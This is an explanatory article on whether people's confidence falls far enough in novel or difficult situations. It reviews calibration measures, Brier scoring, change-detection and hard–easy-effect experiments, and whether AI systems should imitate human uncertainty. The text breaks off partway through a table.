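# Do people become less confident in novel situations, and should AI systems copy them?

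## What exactly is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Psychologists and forecasters use "confidence" to mean the probability a person gives to their own answer being right. People express it in words ("I'm fairly sure"), in numbers ("80%") or in the bets they will take. AI systems produce something comparable. An image classifier attaches a probability to each label, and a chatbot can write a percentage next to its answer. A common view is that people become less confident in new situations, and that this keeps them out of trouble. It also holds that AI systems lack this reflex and that their designers should add it.

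*How AI Handles Uncertainty* (Davey, 2018) states the view plainly. It is an interview with the computer scientist Brian Ziebart, who wants to train AI systems on the disagreements among human annotators, published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In Davey's example, a driver who spots an unknown object on the road slows down, watches how the other cars respond, and considers swerving if she can do so safely. An object detector trained on clean, well-lit pictures might be right 80% of the time by day and 40% on a rainy night, yet remain just as confident. Ziebart attributes this to the assumption, common in statistical models, that future data will look a lot like past data. The driver and the percentages are both illustrations, and Davey cites no study of how drivers behave.

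A comment on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and reasoning, goes further. The commenter is very probably Roger Dearnaley, because he claims as his own a post that *Value Learning*, a page on the forum's wiki by joaolkf and RogerDearnaley, lists under that name. He says that people not only grow unsure but also dislike gambling with the unknown and assume that an outcome they can't foresee is probably bad, though they may also look for a safe way to find out. He thinks this is instinct, suspects that most vertebrates share it, and considers it a decent approximation to a correction that statisticians make on purpose, which is to rate an option lower the less they know about it. He cites papers on the statistics but relies on everyday observation for his claims about people.

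These two claims differ slightly. Davey's driver doubts her own judgment, while Dearnaley's person expects bad results. Suppose a hiker finds an unfamiliar mushroom, puts the chance that it is poisonous at 5%, and leaves it alone. Her caution is sensible, but she is still confident, because she is 95% sure that the mushroom is safe.

So it helps to break the view into four claims:

1. People's confidence falls in new situations.
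2. It falls as far as their accuracy does.
3. People act more cautiously as a result.
4. AI systems should copy them.

Each of these claims could be true without the next one being true. People could become less confident and still be far too confident, if their accuracy dropped faster than their confidence. They could also be exactly as unsure as they should be and not act on it. For example, a driver may know that she can't identify the object in the road but not slow down because she is late for work. Even if people did all of this well, they could be a poor model for a machine. A driver who slows down loses only a few seconds, but in other settings hesitation does more harm. Situations that are novel to a machine are often familiar to people, so a machine that copied human doubts would have some of them in the wrong places. A method that isn't based on people might also work better.

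There would still be reason to change AI systems if people turned out to be bad at lowering their confidence in novel situations. A detector that was right 40% of the time but reported 80% confidence would need fixing regardless of how drivers behave. Its designers would just need a standard other than human behavior.

### Confidence and the ways it goes wrong

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Someone who reports 75% confidence on many questions and gets 75% of them right is perfectly calibrated at that level. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) applies this test to both people and language models.

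Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Researchers often call it "sensitivity" or "resolution". One way to measure it is to repeatedly pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and count how often the right one had the higher confidence. A score of 50% means the confidence ratings were useless, and 100% means they separated the answers perfectly. Steyvers and Peters report about 78% for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, on multiple-choice questions. Its ratings were therefore informative, even though it was overconfident on those questions.

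*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives an invented example that shows the difference between calibration and discrimination more clearly. A woman taking a general knowledge test rates every answer she gets right as 90% likely to be right, and every answer she gets wrong as 80% likely. She gets 60% of the questions right, so her average confidence of 86% is far too high. Yet anyone who knew her habits could read "80%" as "wrong" and never be misled. A weather forecaster who gives every day of the year the same chance of rain, the yearly average, has the opposite problem. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes poor calibration as making users misinterpret a score, and zero discrimination as leaving the score with no information.

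Discrimination tends to get worse whenever a task gets harder, even if the person's insight into their own thinking hasn't changed. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who performs at chance. Half of the answers are right, but only by luck, and nobody could tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. So if people's confidence discriminates less well on unfamiliar material, the reason may simply be that the material was hard.

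Fleming and Lau's preferred remedy is to compare d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of stimulus apart, with meta-d′. Meta-d′ is the value of d′ that would have produced the person's confidence ratings if the person were an ideal judge of their own performance. When the two are equal, the ratings use all the evidence that went into the decision. A meta-d′/d′ ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of that evidence is lost between the decision and the rating. This method doesn't work with one overall self-assessment, such as "how good is your memory, from 1 to 10?", because a single rating can't show whether someone is generally boastful or blind to particular mistakes.

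It also matters when researchers ask people how confident they are. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, a review of 83 studies, separates confidence in a choice already made from predictions about whether one will later recall something. The two draw on distinct cognitive resources, and the review warns against using them interchangeably. "I doubt I'll do well here" and "I doubt that answer was right" both express lower confidence, but evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other.

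Overconfidence covers at least three different mistakes, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes. Overestimation is thinking that one's score or ability is higher than it is, like a student who believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three. Overplacement is thinking that one ranks higher against other people than one does, like a student who believes she came first when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is correct. Researchers usually test for it by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains it. These ranges contain the correct number less than half the time.

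Someone can be humble in one of these ways and overconfident in another. Moore and Healy describe an experiment in which students estimated their chances of beating a fellow student in a quiz about the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon. The average estimate was 6%. Ties aside, one of the two students must win, so the true average must be close to 50%. In a sense this is a dramatic loss of confidence on an unfamiliar topic, but it concerns how the students compared themselves with others. It doesn't show whether they would have been too sure of their individual answers.

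The most popular method in the field doesn't separate two of the three kinds of overconfidence. Roughly 74% of the studies of overestimation that Moore and Healy counted asked people how sure they were of each separate answer. One famous question was whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. A person who is too sure of having picked the right option is both overestimating their performance and being too certain of a belief, and researchers can't distinguish the two errors from that one rating. Asking people to estimate their total score as well helps to separate them.

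### What makes a situation new

"New" is as ambiguous as "confident". An unfamiliar situation, such as a first drive on the left-hand side of the road, is new to a particular person or system, though others may know it well. An unprecedented situation has no close parallel in anyone's experience. Economists who tried in 2016 to forecast the effects of Britain leaving the European Union were in roughly this position, since no member state had ever left. Under changed conditions, the setting is familiar but the rules that govern it are different, as when the road someone drives every morning has iced over since the day before.

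A driver who is new to driving on the left will almost certainly notice that something is different, but a driver on black ice may not. This matters for the comparison with machines because the complaint about AI systems is largely that they fail to detect the change. A study in which the experimenter announces that the rules are about to change tests how people respond to novelty they know about, and can't show whether they would have detected it themselves.

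Davey's example has a related weakness. It compares a person who faces an object she has never seen with a detector that faces a rainy night, which is unfamiliar to the detector but which most people have seen many times. Engineers call the detector's situation distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A fairer test would give the person and the detector something equally far from their own experience, but it isn't obvious how to measure that distance for either one.

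All of these kinds of novelty differ from difficulty. Roulette is familiar, but a player who bets on red should still be a little less than 50% confident of winning. Finding the bread in a foreign supermarket is a new problem but an easy one. Dearnaley draws a similar distinction in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, a post about what an AI system would need in order to do science safely. Sometimes a person knows which model of the world applies, but the model gives only odds. They can then place informed bets and expect to break even. At other times the person doesn't know which model applies, or may not have thought of the right one. Dearnaley calls this Knightian uncertainty, a term that goes back to the economist Frank Knight.

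He adds that practically every scientific model works only within some range. Nobody predicts the behavior of an ecosystem from particle physics, for example. Models usually come with some guidance about where they stop working, but that guidance can be wrong too. Novelty here means the suspicion that one is outside the model's range, which doesn't arise in roulette.

Suppose that people average 80% confidence on familiar questions and 70% on new ones. They might be responding to the novelty, or they might have noticed only that the new questions were hard, as they would with hard questions on a subject they knew well. To tell these apart, a researcher needs familiar questions that people get right as rarely as the new ones. If confidence on those is also 70%, novelty had no additional effect on confidence.

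### A worked example

Suppose a person answers two-option questions and states her confidence in each answer. On familiar questions she gets 80% right and her confidence is 80%. On new questions she gets 55% right, barely better than guessing, and her confidence is 70%.

Her average confidence fell by 10 points in the new situation, but her accuracy fell by 25 points. Her overconfidence, meaning her average confidence minus the percentage of answers she got right, therefore rose from 0 to 15 points. One researcher could correctly report that she becomes less confident in unfamiliar situations, while another could correctly report that she becomes overconfident in them. They would appear to disagree even though they used the same data.

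The missing 15 points can cost her money. Suppose she is offered a bet on each answer that wins her $1 if she is right and loses her $2 if she is wrong. The bet is worth taking if her chance of being right is above two thirds. On familiar questions she should accept, and she gains 40 cents a question on average. On new questions her confidence falls to 70%, but that is still above two thirds, so she keeps accepting and loses an average of 35 cents a question.

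A scoring rule puts a number on this kind of error. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write the person's confidence as *f*, a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome as *c*, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score for one answer is (*f* − *c*)², and the Brier score is the average over all answers. Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is

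*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²

which rearranges to

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first term depends only on how often the person is right. The second is the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy, which is zero when *f* equals *p*. Nobody can improve their expected score by reporting a confidence above or below the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

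| | Share right | Confidence | Overconfidence | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0.16 |
| New questions | 55% | 70% | 15 points | 0.27 |
| New questions, had confidence fallen far enough | 55% | 55% | 0 points | 0.2475 |

Her score worsens by 0.11 between the familiar questions and the new ones. Most of that, 0.0875, comes from knowing less, and she could not have avoided it by adjusting her confidence. The remaining 0.0225 comes from being 15 points too sure (0.15 squared). This excess confidence outweighs the benefit of the little she knows about the new subject. She scores 0.27, while someone who knows nothing about it and says 50% to everything gets a better score, 0.25.

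The example also shows why a worse raw score in a new situation doesn't prove overconfidence. Even with perfect calibration, she would have scored 0.2475. Fleming and Lau set out a standard way of splitting the score that accounts for this. The Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a calibration term that measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, minus a resolution term that measures discrimination. Here the outcome variance is 0.2475 and the calibration term is 0.0225. Resolution is zero because she gave every new question the same 70%, which didn't separate the better answers from the worse.

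Their second woman, who said 90% when right and 80% when wrong, scores 0.262, which is also worse than saying 50% throughout. But her ratings separate her right answers from her wrong ones perfectly, so relabeling her 90s as 100% and her 80s as 0% would bring her score to a perfect zero. Relabeling can bring the first woman only from 0.27 to 0.2475, because her ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An overconfident person or system that discriminates well is therefore much better than its raw score suggests, provided that the relabeling learned on familiar questions still holds on new ones, which is not guaranteed.

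### Evidence for each claim

To show that confidence falls, a study has to compare the same people, or closely comparable people, in familiar and new situations. It can't take the results for familiar situations from another experiment on the assumption that people have a fixed level of confidence. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, looked for that kind of stability across different tasks, times and measures. They found some consistency within individuals, but the evidence was mixed and overconfidence varied with the situation. To show that confidence falls far enough, the study must also record how often people were right. A lot of everyday evidence for the view leaves this out. For example, an anecdote about a nervous newcomer shows that she was nervous but doesn't include a count of her mistakes.

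Evidence about caution has to include both what people did and what they thought the odds were. A driver who slows down for an object in the road may doubt her own judgment. Or she may be confident that it is a plastic bag and slow down anyway, because even a small chance of hitting a rock justifies braking lightly. An observer who sees only the braking can't tell which explanation is right. In the betting example, by contrast, a real loss of confidence doesn't change behavior. To test whether doubt causes caution, an experimenter would hold the stakes fixed, change only how sure people are, and see whether their choices change.

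No experiment on people alone could establish that AI systems should copy them. The useful test would compare a system that imitates human confidence with one that learns from right and wrong answers under a proper scoring rule, using inputs unlike anything in either system's training. Even if the imitator did better, the result would need interpretation. Steyvers and Peters point out that people who look over- or underconfident may be behaving optimally given their goals, for instance if they care above all about avoiding confident mistakes. If a system copied their stated confidence, its own would reflect those goals too, whether or not they suited its task.

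## Does confidence fall when people see that conditions have changed?

The best evidence that confidence falls comes from learning experiments in which people follow a random sequence whose rules change without warning. Because the experimenters know the rules, when each change happens and everything the participant has seen, they can calculate how confident a perfect reasoner would be at any point and compare the participant's confidence with that.

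### Following a stream of As and Bs

Meyniel, Schlunegger and Dehaene (2015), in *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning*, gave 18 adults four sequences of 380 items. Each item was either A or B, which were vowel sounds in some sequences and tilted lines of dots in others. The chance of an A depended on the item before it. For example, it might be 80% after an A but only 30% after a B. These transition probabilities stayed the same for 75 items on average, then jumped to new random values between 10% and 90%.

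The sequence paused roughly every 15 items, and the participant estimated the probability that the next item would be an A or a B. She then rated how sure she was of that estimate, on a slider from "not at all sure" to "completely sure". Being sure of the estimate is different from being sure what the next item will be. Someone who has watched a fair coin land a thousand times can be very sure that the chance of heads is 50% without knowing how the next toss will land.

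The standard of comparison is the "ideal observer", a calculation that applies Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, to everything seen so far. It produces a probability distribution over the possible values of a transition probability. The mean of that distribution is the estimate, and confidence is minus the logarithm of its variance, so a narrower distribution means higher confidence.

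Suppose the observer estimates how often an A follows an A. If it starts by treating every frequency as equally likely and sees *k* repeats in *n* chances, its estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The standard deviation, a measure of how far the plausible values lie from that estimate, shrinks as *n* grows.

| What the observer has to go on | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 29 points |
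| 3 repeats in 4 chances | 67% | 18 points |
| 30 repeats in 40 chances | 74% | 7 points |
| The same 40 chances, but an even chance that the rules have just jumped | 62% | 24 points |

The last row shows why confidence should fall. If the rules have changed abruptly, the 40 earlier observations no longer apply. The observer isn't certain that they have, so it allows for both possibilities, and its spread more than triples. New items then provide evidence about the new rules, and confidence rises again, quickly at first and then more slowly.

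People's confidence ratings changed in the same way. Meyniel and colleagues found that participants were less confident just after items that made the ideal observer revise its estimate sharply, and more confident the more items they had seen since the last jump the observer detected. They were also more accurate when they felt more confident. *Brain dynamics for confidence-weighted learning* (Meyniel, 2020) found the same pattern in 24 more people.

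### Doubting something one has not observed

These results leave open how people do it. Old observations may fade from memory, so that people are always a little unsure of anything they haven't seen recently. Or any surprise may lower their confidence in general. Heilbron and Meyniel (2019), in *Confidence resets reveal hierarchical adaptive learning in humans*, designed a test that could rule out these explanations. They used nearly the same task and analyzed the answers of 23 people.

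A participant who has learned that As rarely repeat, and then hears seven in a row, should suspect that the rules have changed. In this task the two transition probabilities always jumped at the same moment, so she also has reason to doubt what she knew about which item follows a B, even though she heard no Bs during the run. Heilbron and Meyniel asked people about B just before and just after such runs, and also around equally long runs that weren't suspicious because As had already been repeating often.

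On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence about B fell by 0.12 on average after the suspicious runs. After the other runs it fell by 0.02, too little to distinguish from no change. Fading memory can't explain the difference, because people had gone without a B for about as long in both cases.

To test whether general surprise could explain the drop in confidence, Heilbron and Meyniel ran a second group of 21 people for whom the two probabilities jumped separately. A suspicious run of As was just as surprising to this group, but it gave no information about B. Their confidence about B did not differ reliably after the two kinds of run. This part of the evidence is weaker, because the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). Still, the most natural reading is that people lowered their confidence because they inferred that the rules had changed, and that they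 lowered it where the change mattered.

However, people's confidence tracked the ideal observer's only very roughly. The correlation between people's probability estimates and the ideal observer's was 0.56 on average, but for confidence it was only 0.19, which means the ideal observer's confidence accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a person's ratings. Meyniel's later experiment gave similar correlations, 0.62 and 0.23. Some of the mismatch is probably noise in how people use a slider, but a single rating would still reveal little about whether the rules had changed.

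### Catching particles in a bucket

A second task gives the same result with many more people. Loosen, Seow and Hauser tested 330 people online for *Consistency within change* (2024), and retested 219 of them about three months later. Participants placed a bucket on the edge of a circle to catch a particle that flew out from the center, and rated from 1 to 100 how confident they were of catching it. The particle usually landed near the same spot, but on each turn the spot had a one-in-eight chance of moving somewhere else. Confidence dropped after these moves and recovered over the next few turns.

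This test is easier than the one with As and Bs. Participants can see when their bucket misses, and they lose ten points, so they may feel less confident simply because they have just failed. That can't be the whole explanation, because confidence also depended on how far away the particle had landed, even after Loosen and colleagues controlled for whether it was a hit or a miss. They also excluded 19 people from the first session for being significantly less confident after hits than after misses. This will exaggerate the average drop in confidence somewhat, though 19 people can hardly account for it.

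### What participants knew beforehand

In all of these experiments, people had a great deal of help because they already knew that changes happened and what kind to expect. Meyniel, Schlunegger and Dehaene explained the jumps with an interactive display on which participants could trigger one themselves. Heilbron and Meyniel had people practice spotting changes for about 12 minutes. In *Atypical action updating in a dynamic environment associated with adolescent obsessive–compulsive disorder* (2022), Marzuki, Vaghi and colleagues used the bucket task with teenagers and told them at the start that the landing place would sometimes move. The experiments still test whether participants could notice a change, since they didn't know when one would come.

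The result about B depended on telling people whether the two probabilities jumped together or separately. They used this information well, but they could not have worked it out reliably for themselves. Heilbron and Meyniel calculated that even the ideal observer would be only moderately certain of it after watching a participant's entire experiment.

The possible changes were also few and simple. A transition probability could move up or down and a landing place could move around a circle, but no third stimulus ever replaced the As and Bs. In Dearnaley's terms, people knew which model of the world applied and were uncertain only about the numbers in it. The experiments are therefore good evidence about changed conditions of a familiar type, but much weaker evidence about events outside everyone's experience, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, when firms and forecasters had no list of possible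 changes to choose from.

Even with this help, people missed many of the jumps. In the 2015 experiment, the rate at which they correctly reported jumps was only 0.23 higher than their false alarm rate, where a difference of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tended to miss jumps when the sequence gave little sign of one, so the misses weren't mainly due to carelessness. But someone who misses a change stays as confident as before, even if the miss was reasonable.

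A slider also can't show whether confidence falls far enough. Meyniel, Schlunegger and Dehaene point out that a given degree of certainty has no correct position on the scale, so their design can test only whether ratings rise and fall at the right times. To find out whether people are too sure, researchers need to ask for answers that have a correct value.

### Reacting too little and too much

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) showed participants ten balls that a computer drew one at a time. The computer started with an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, it had a fixed chance of switching permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. Participants knew the contents of both urns and the chance of a switch. After each ball, they stated the probability that the switch had already happened. The higher this probability, the less confident they were that the old conditions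 still held.

The right answer depends heavily on the setting. Suppose the first two balls are both blue. In one setting the urns are split 60/40 and there is a 5% chance of a switch before each draw. In the other they are split 90/10 and the chance is 10%. For each possible history, one multiplies the chance of that history by the chance that it would produce two blue balls:

| | 60/40 urns, 5% chance of a switch | 90/10 urns, 10% chance of a switch |
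|---|---|---|
| Switch before the first ball | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0180 | 0.10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0810 |
| Switch before the second ball | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0114 | 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0081 |
| No switch | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.1444 | 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0081 |
| Probability of a switch | 17% | 92% |

After seeing the same two balls, someone should be fairly sure that nothing has changed in the first setting and nearly certain that something has changed in the second. A person who looked only at the balls might put the chance of a change at 50% in both, which would be an overreaction in the first setting and an underreaction in the second.

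Massey and Wu found a milder version of this, which they call system neglect. People respond mainly to the signals they see and give too little weight to the system that produces them. They underreact most often when signals are precise and changes are frequent, and overreact most often when signals are noisy and changes are rare.

The overall balance between underreaction and overreaction varied with the task. In the first experiment, with 40 people, they underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings. The shortfall was largest with 90/10 urns and a 20% chance of a switch, where a blue ball should typically have raised the stated probability by 23 points, but people raised it by 12.

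The second experiment is the most convincing. When the right answer is close to 0% or 100%, random errors can only go one way, which can look like a bias. Massey and Wu therefore chose sequences for which the right final answer was always near 40%, 50% or 60%, whichever urns were used. People still overestimated the chance of a switch most when signals were noisy and changes rare, and underestimated it most when signals were precise and changes common. Of the 32 participants, 29 leaned this way.

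In the third experiment, 50 people predicted the color of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct prediction. An ideal player should predict blue as soon as the blue urn is the more likely source. In the noisiest and most stable setting, people first predicted blue when the true probability of a switch averaged 11%. In the most precise and unstable setting, they waited until it averaged 90%.

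Those two figures probably overstate the error. When the balls are very informative, a single blue one can raise the probability from 20% to 69%, so an ideal player would also tend to switch at well above 50%. When 40% of the first urn's balls are blue, some people may have occasionally guessed blue without believing that anything had changed.

Practice doesn't remove the bias. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave 240 students 20 rounds each with the same pair of urns and the same chance of a switch. After every round, they told the students when the switch had come. The bias shrank only modestly, mostly where the signals were precise. In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) found the same bias in 30 people who did the task in a brain scanner.

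People become less sure of the old rules when they see signs of change, but the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much they should doubt them. The same reaction would be reasonable in some environments and too weak or too strong in others. Confidence can also be too high when nothing has changed. On general knowledge questions, for example, people tend to be most overconfident when the questions are hard, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect.

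### Going beyond the examples

People can also face a novel situation when no rule has changed, if they have to extend a pattern beyond the examples they have seen. A gardener who knows how plants respond to one to four liters of water a week might have to guess what ten liters would do. The further an amount is from those she has seen, the less certain she should be.

Suppose she has one measurement at each of 1, 2, 3 and 4 liters, each subject to random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm of growth, and she fits a straight line. The standard error of the line's height at *x* liters, meaning its typical error there, is

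√(1/4 + (*x* − 2.5)²/5) cm.

That comes to 0.5 cm in the middle of her data, 0.8 cm at 4 liters and 3.4 cm at 10. Even these figures are too optimistic if growth doesn't follow a straight line, and 10 liters may well drown the plant.

There is less evidence on whether people's confidence falls in this way than on hidden changes. *Bayesian regression explains how human participants handle parameter uncertainty* describes a task in which people saw four points at a time, much like the gardener's. According to its review, researchers had studied which functions people can learn and how well they extrapolate them, but no known experiment had established whether people handle uncertainty about the curve itself as Bayesian regression does. That method considers many possible curves and weights each by how well it fits the data, so its predictions cover a wider range where data are lacking.

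*Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* uses a related approach, Gaussian process regression, which also considers many possible functions at once. According to the paper, such models can explain why people find some functions harder to learn than others and why their extrapolations are biased. These results are about people's guesses, and a model can predict someone's guesses well without matching how confident she is in them. To test confidence directly, researchers could ask people for both a guess and a range at several distances from the examples, then check whether the ranges widened as fast as the errors grew.

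## Does confidence fall far enough on hard or unfamiliar questions?

Researchers can compare how sure people are with how often they are right by asking questions with known answers, such as "Which city has more people, Las Vegas or Miami?" Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe the typical result. When people say they are 70% sure, they are right about 60% of the time, and when they say they are 90% sure, they are right about 75% of the time. Even when they say they are certain, they are right only about 80% of the time, yet they are willing to bet money on those answers.

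These figures show that people are generally too sure of themselves. To find out whether confidence falls far enough on hard questions, researchers also have to vary the difficulty and compare the drop in confidence with the drop in accuracy.

### The hard–easy effect

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, compared 16 experiments with two-option questions. The share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two were closely correlated (0.91), so people did respond to difficulty. But average confidence never fell below 65%, while someone guessing between two options should report 50%.

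Two of their tasks were close to impossible. In one, people judged whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch, and were right 53% of the time. In the other, they predicted from price charts whether stocks would be up or down three weeks later, and were right 47% of the time. On both tasks, high confidence was no sign that an answer was right.

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff later measured how far the drop in confidence falls short. They asked 500 questions about which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, and which of two historical events came first. They set each question's difficulty in advance by comparing the two numbers behind it. A question is probably easy if one city has ten times as many people as the other, and probably hard if it has 10% more. People got 81.4% of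 the easier half right and 57.8% of the harder half.

For each person, they then divided the fall in average confidence between the two halves by the fall in accuracy. A result of 1 means confidence fell as far as accuracy, and 0 means it didn't fall at all. Twelve people without special training averaged 0.37. At that rate, a 24-point fall in accuracy goes with a 9-point fall in confidence. Ten of the twelve were underconfident on the easier half, and the group was overconfident on the harder half. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that such people's confidence would roughly match their accuracy on a test where they got 78% of the answers correct.

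Eight people who knew the research on overconfidence well, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, took the same test. All eight were underconfident, apparently because they were determined not to make the well-known mistake. They got 75% of the questions right with an average confidence of 68%. They also adjusted better to difficulty, but their average was still only 0.60. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that this adjustment is hard to improve because people have no separate information about difficulty. A question seems hard to someone because she feels unsure of the answer, so if she feels too sure, it will also seem too easy.

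### Doctors with hard cases

Professionals can show the same pattern in their own field. In a 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues, 118 American general internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They received each case in stages, starting with the patient's history and ending with definitive test results. At each stage they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

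The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly, but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. If 6.4 means a 64% chance of being right, confidence fell by 8 percentage points while accuracy fell by almost 50. The ratio of the fall in confidence to the fall in accuracy is about 0.16, less than half the ratio for the untrained people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment. A doctor who marks 6 may not mean exactly 60%, but the fall in confidence is small however the scale is interpreted.

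More confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests. According to *Bold and Wrong*, an article from CRICO, which insures Harvard-affiliated doctors, most did not seek more tests or consultations for the harder cases. They did ask for more reference materials, so the difficulty had some effect on their behavior.

### Moore and Healy's model

Confidence can fall too little even if people reason well. Moore and Healy explain this with a student who expects a quiz to be of ordinary difficulty. After taking it, she has only a rough impression of how she did. If it seems to have gone terribly, it may have, or she may be misjudging a decent performance. Her best estimate is therefore between what she expected and what she now thinks happened, which is too high if she did do terribly.

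Suppose she expected to get 6 out of 10, and she gives equal weight to that expectation and to her impression, which is accurate on average. If she got 2, she will estimate 4, and if she got 9, she will estimate 7.5.

She knows even less about how other students did. Her own experience gives her some idea of how hard the quiz was for everyone, but it also reflects her own luck and knowledge. So she should give it less weight when she estimates their scores, perhaps a quarter. If everyone gets the same score, her estimates are:

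| | Hard quiz | Easy quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's true score | 2 | 9 |
| Her estimate of her own score | ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4 | ½ × 6 + ½ × 9 = 7.5 |
| Her estimate of the others' scores | ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 2 = 5 | ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 9 = 6.75 |
| Error about herself | 2 too high | 1.5 too low |
| Where she thinks she stands | 1 below average | 0.75 above average |

On the hard quiz, a quiz-taker overestimates her score but also believes that she did worse than the others. This explains why the students gave themselves a 6% chance of winning a quiz about Amazonian plants. They could have been very pessimistic about winning and still have overestimated how many answers they would get right.

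The weights come from Bayes' rule. In Moore and Healy's model, a person's score is *S* + *L*, where *S* is how easy the quiz is for everyone and *L* is her own skill or luck relative to others. Her impression is her true score plus a random error *E*. If all three are independent and follow bell curves, with variances *v*S, *v*L and *v*E, the weight on her impression should be

(*v*S + *v*L)/(*v*S + *v*L + *v*E)

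when she estimates her own score, and

*v*S/(*v*S + *v*L + *v*E)

when she estimates someone else's. The second weight is smaller because her own skill and luck tell her nothing about theirs. The weights of a half and a quarter arise when *v*S and *v*L are equal and *v*E is twice as large as either.

Moore and Healy tested the model on 82 students, each of whom took 18 ten-question quizzes on subjects such as science, movies and geography. The students estimated the probability of each possible score for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant, and a proper scoring rule determined part of their pay. The table gives the estimates they made after taking each quiz but before seeing the answers. The last column is how much better they thought they had done than the other person, minus how much better they had actually done.

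| Quizzes | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

The errors are in the directions the model predicts, and the students' errors about their own scores did not steadily shrink over the 18 quizzes. But these errors are small. Between the easy and the hard quizzes, actual scores fell by 8.15 points and estimated scores by 7.14, which is 88% as far and much better than 37%. The type of question probably explains part of the difference. One hard question asked for the best-selling album of all time. Someone who can't think of an album knows she has no answer, but if she only had to choose between two albums, she might mistake a hunch for knowledge.

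The model shows that an incomplete fall in confidence can be reasonable, but such a fall can still be harmful. The student's compromise is right on average only if quizzes are about as hard as she expects on average. In an unfamiliar situation, her expectations come from other situations. If the new quizzes are consistently harder, she will keep being overconfident until she learns this.

The model also doesn't explain overprecision, which Moore and Healy found at every level of difficulty. The 90% ranges that students gave for the scores before each quiz contained the true score only 55.1% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the ranges they gave afterward. They were therefore most overprecise when they knew least. Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments with similar results, in which between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only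 2%.

### How much of the effect is an artifact?

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argue in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that much of the hard–easy effect comes from how researchers choose questions and analyze the answers.

Quiz writers like surprising facts. Someone asked whether New York or Rome is farther north may choose New York because its winters are colder. This is a sensible guess, since colder cities usually are farther north, but the answer is Rome. If a test contains more questions like this than everyday life does, people will look overconfident even if their confidence matches how often they are right outside the test. Researchers can avoid this problem by drawing questions at random from a defined set, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 people.

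Juslin and colleagues collected results from 95 groups of people who had answered selected questions and 35 groups who had answered randomly drawn ones. Average confidence was 73% for both. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so people were overconfident by 9 points on the selected questions and by 1 point on the random ones. The selected questions were harder, which explains some of that difference. When Juslin and colleagues compared only tests on which people got about 65% right, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 points for random ones.

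The limits of the confidence scale add to the effect. When a question has two possible answers, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so random errors in reporting it can only raise the figure for someone who is really 50% sure and only lower it for someone who is 100% sure. These errors therefore make people look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

Luck has a similar effect. Suppose two groups know the same amount and are both 75% confident, but one happens to get 70% right and the other 80%. If researchers use those results to decide which test was harder, the "hard" test will show 5 points of overconfidence and the "easy" one 5 points of underconfidence, though neither group misjudged anything. Researchers can remove this effect by measuring difficulty on half of the questions and overconfidence on the other half.

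Juslin and colleagues made these corrections to the results of 17 groups from their own laboratory, all with randomly drawn questions. Their estimates imply the following falls in confidence:

| Correction | Fall in confidence for each 10-point fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 points |
| Scale limits | 5.9 points |
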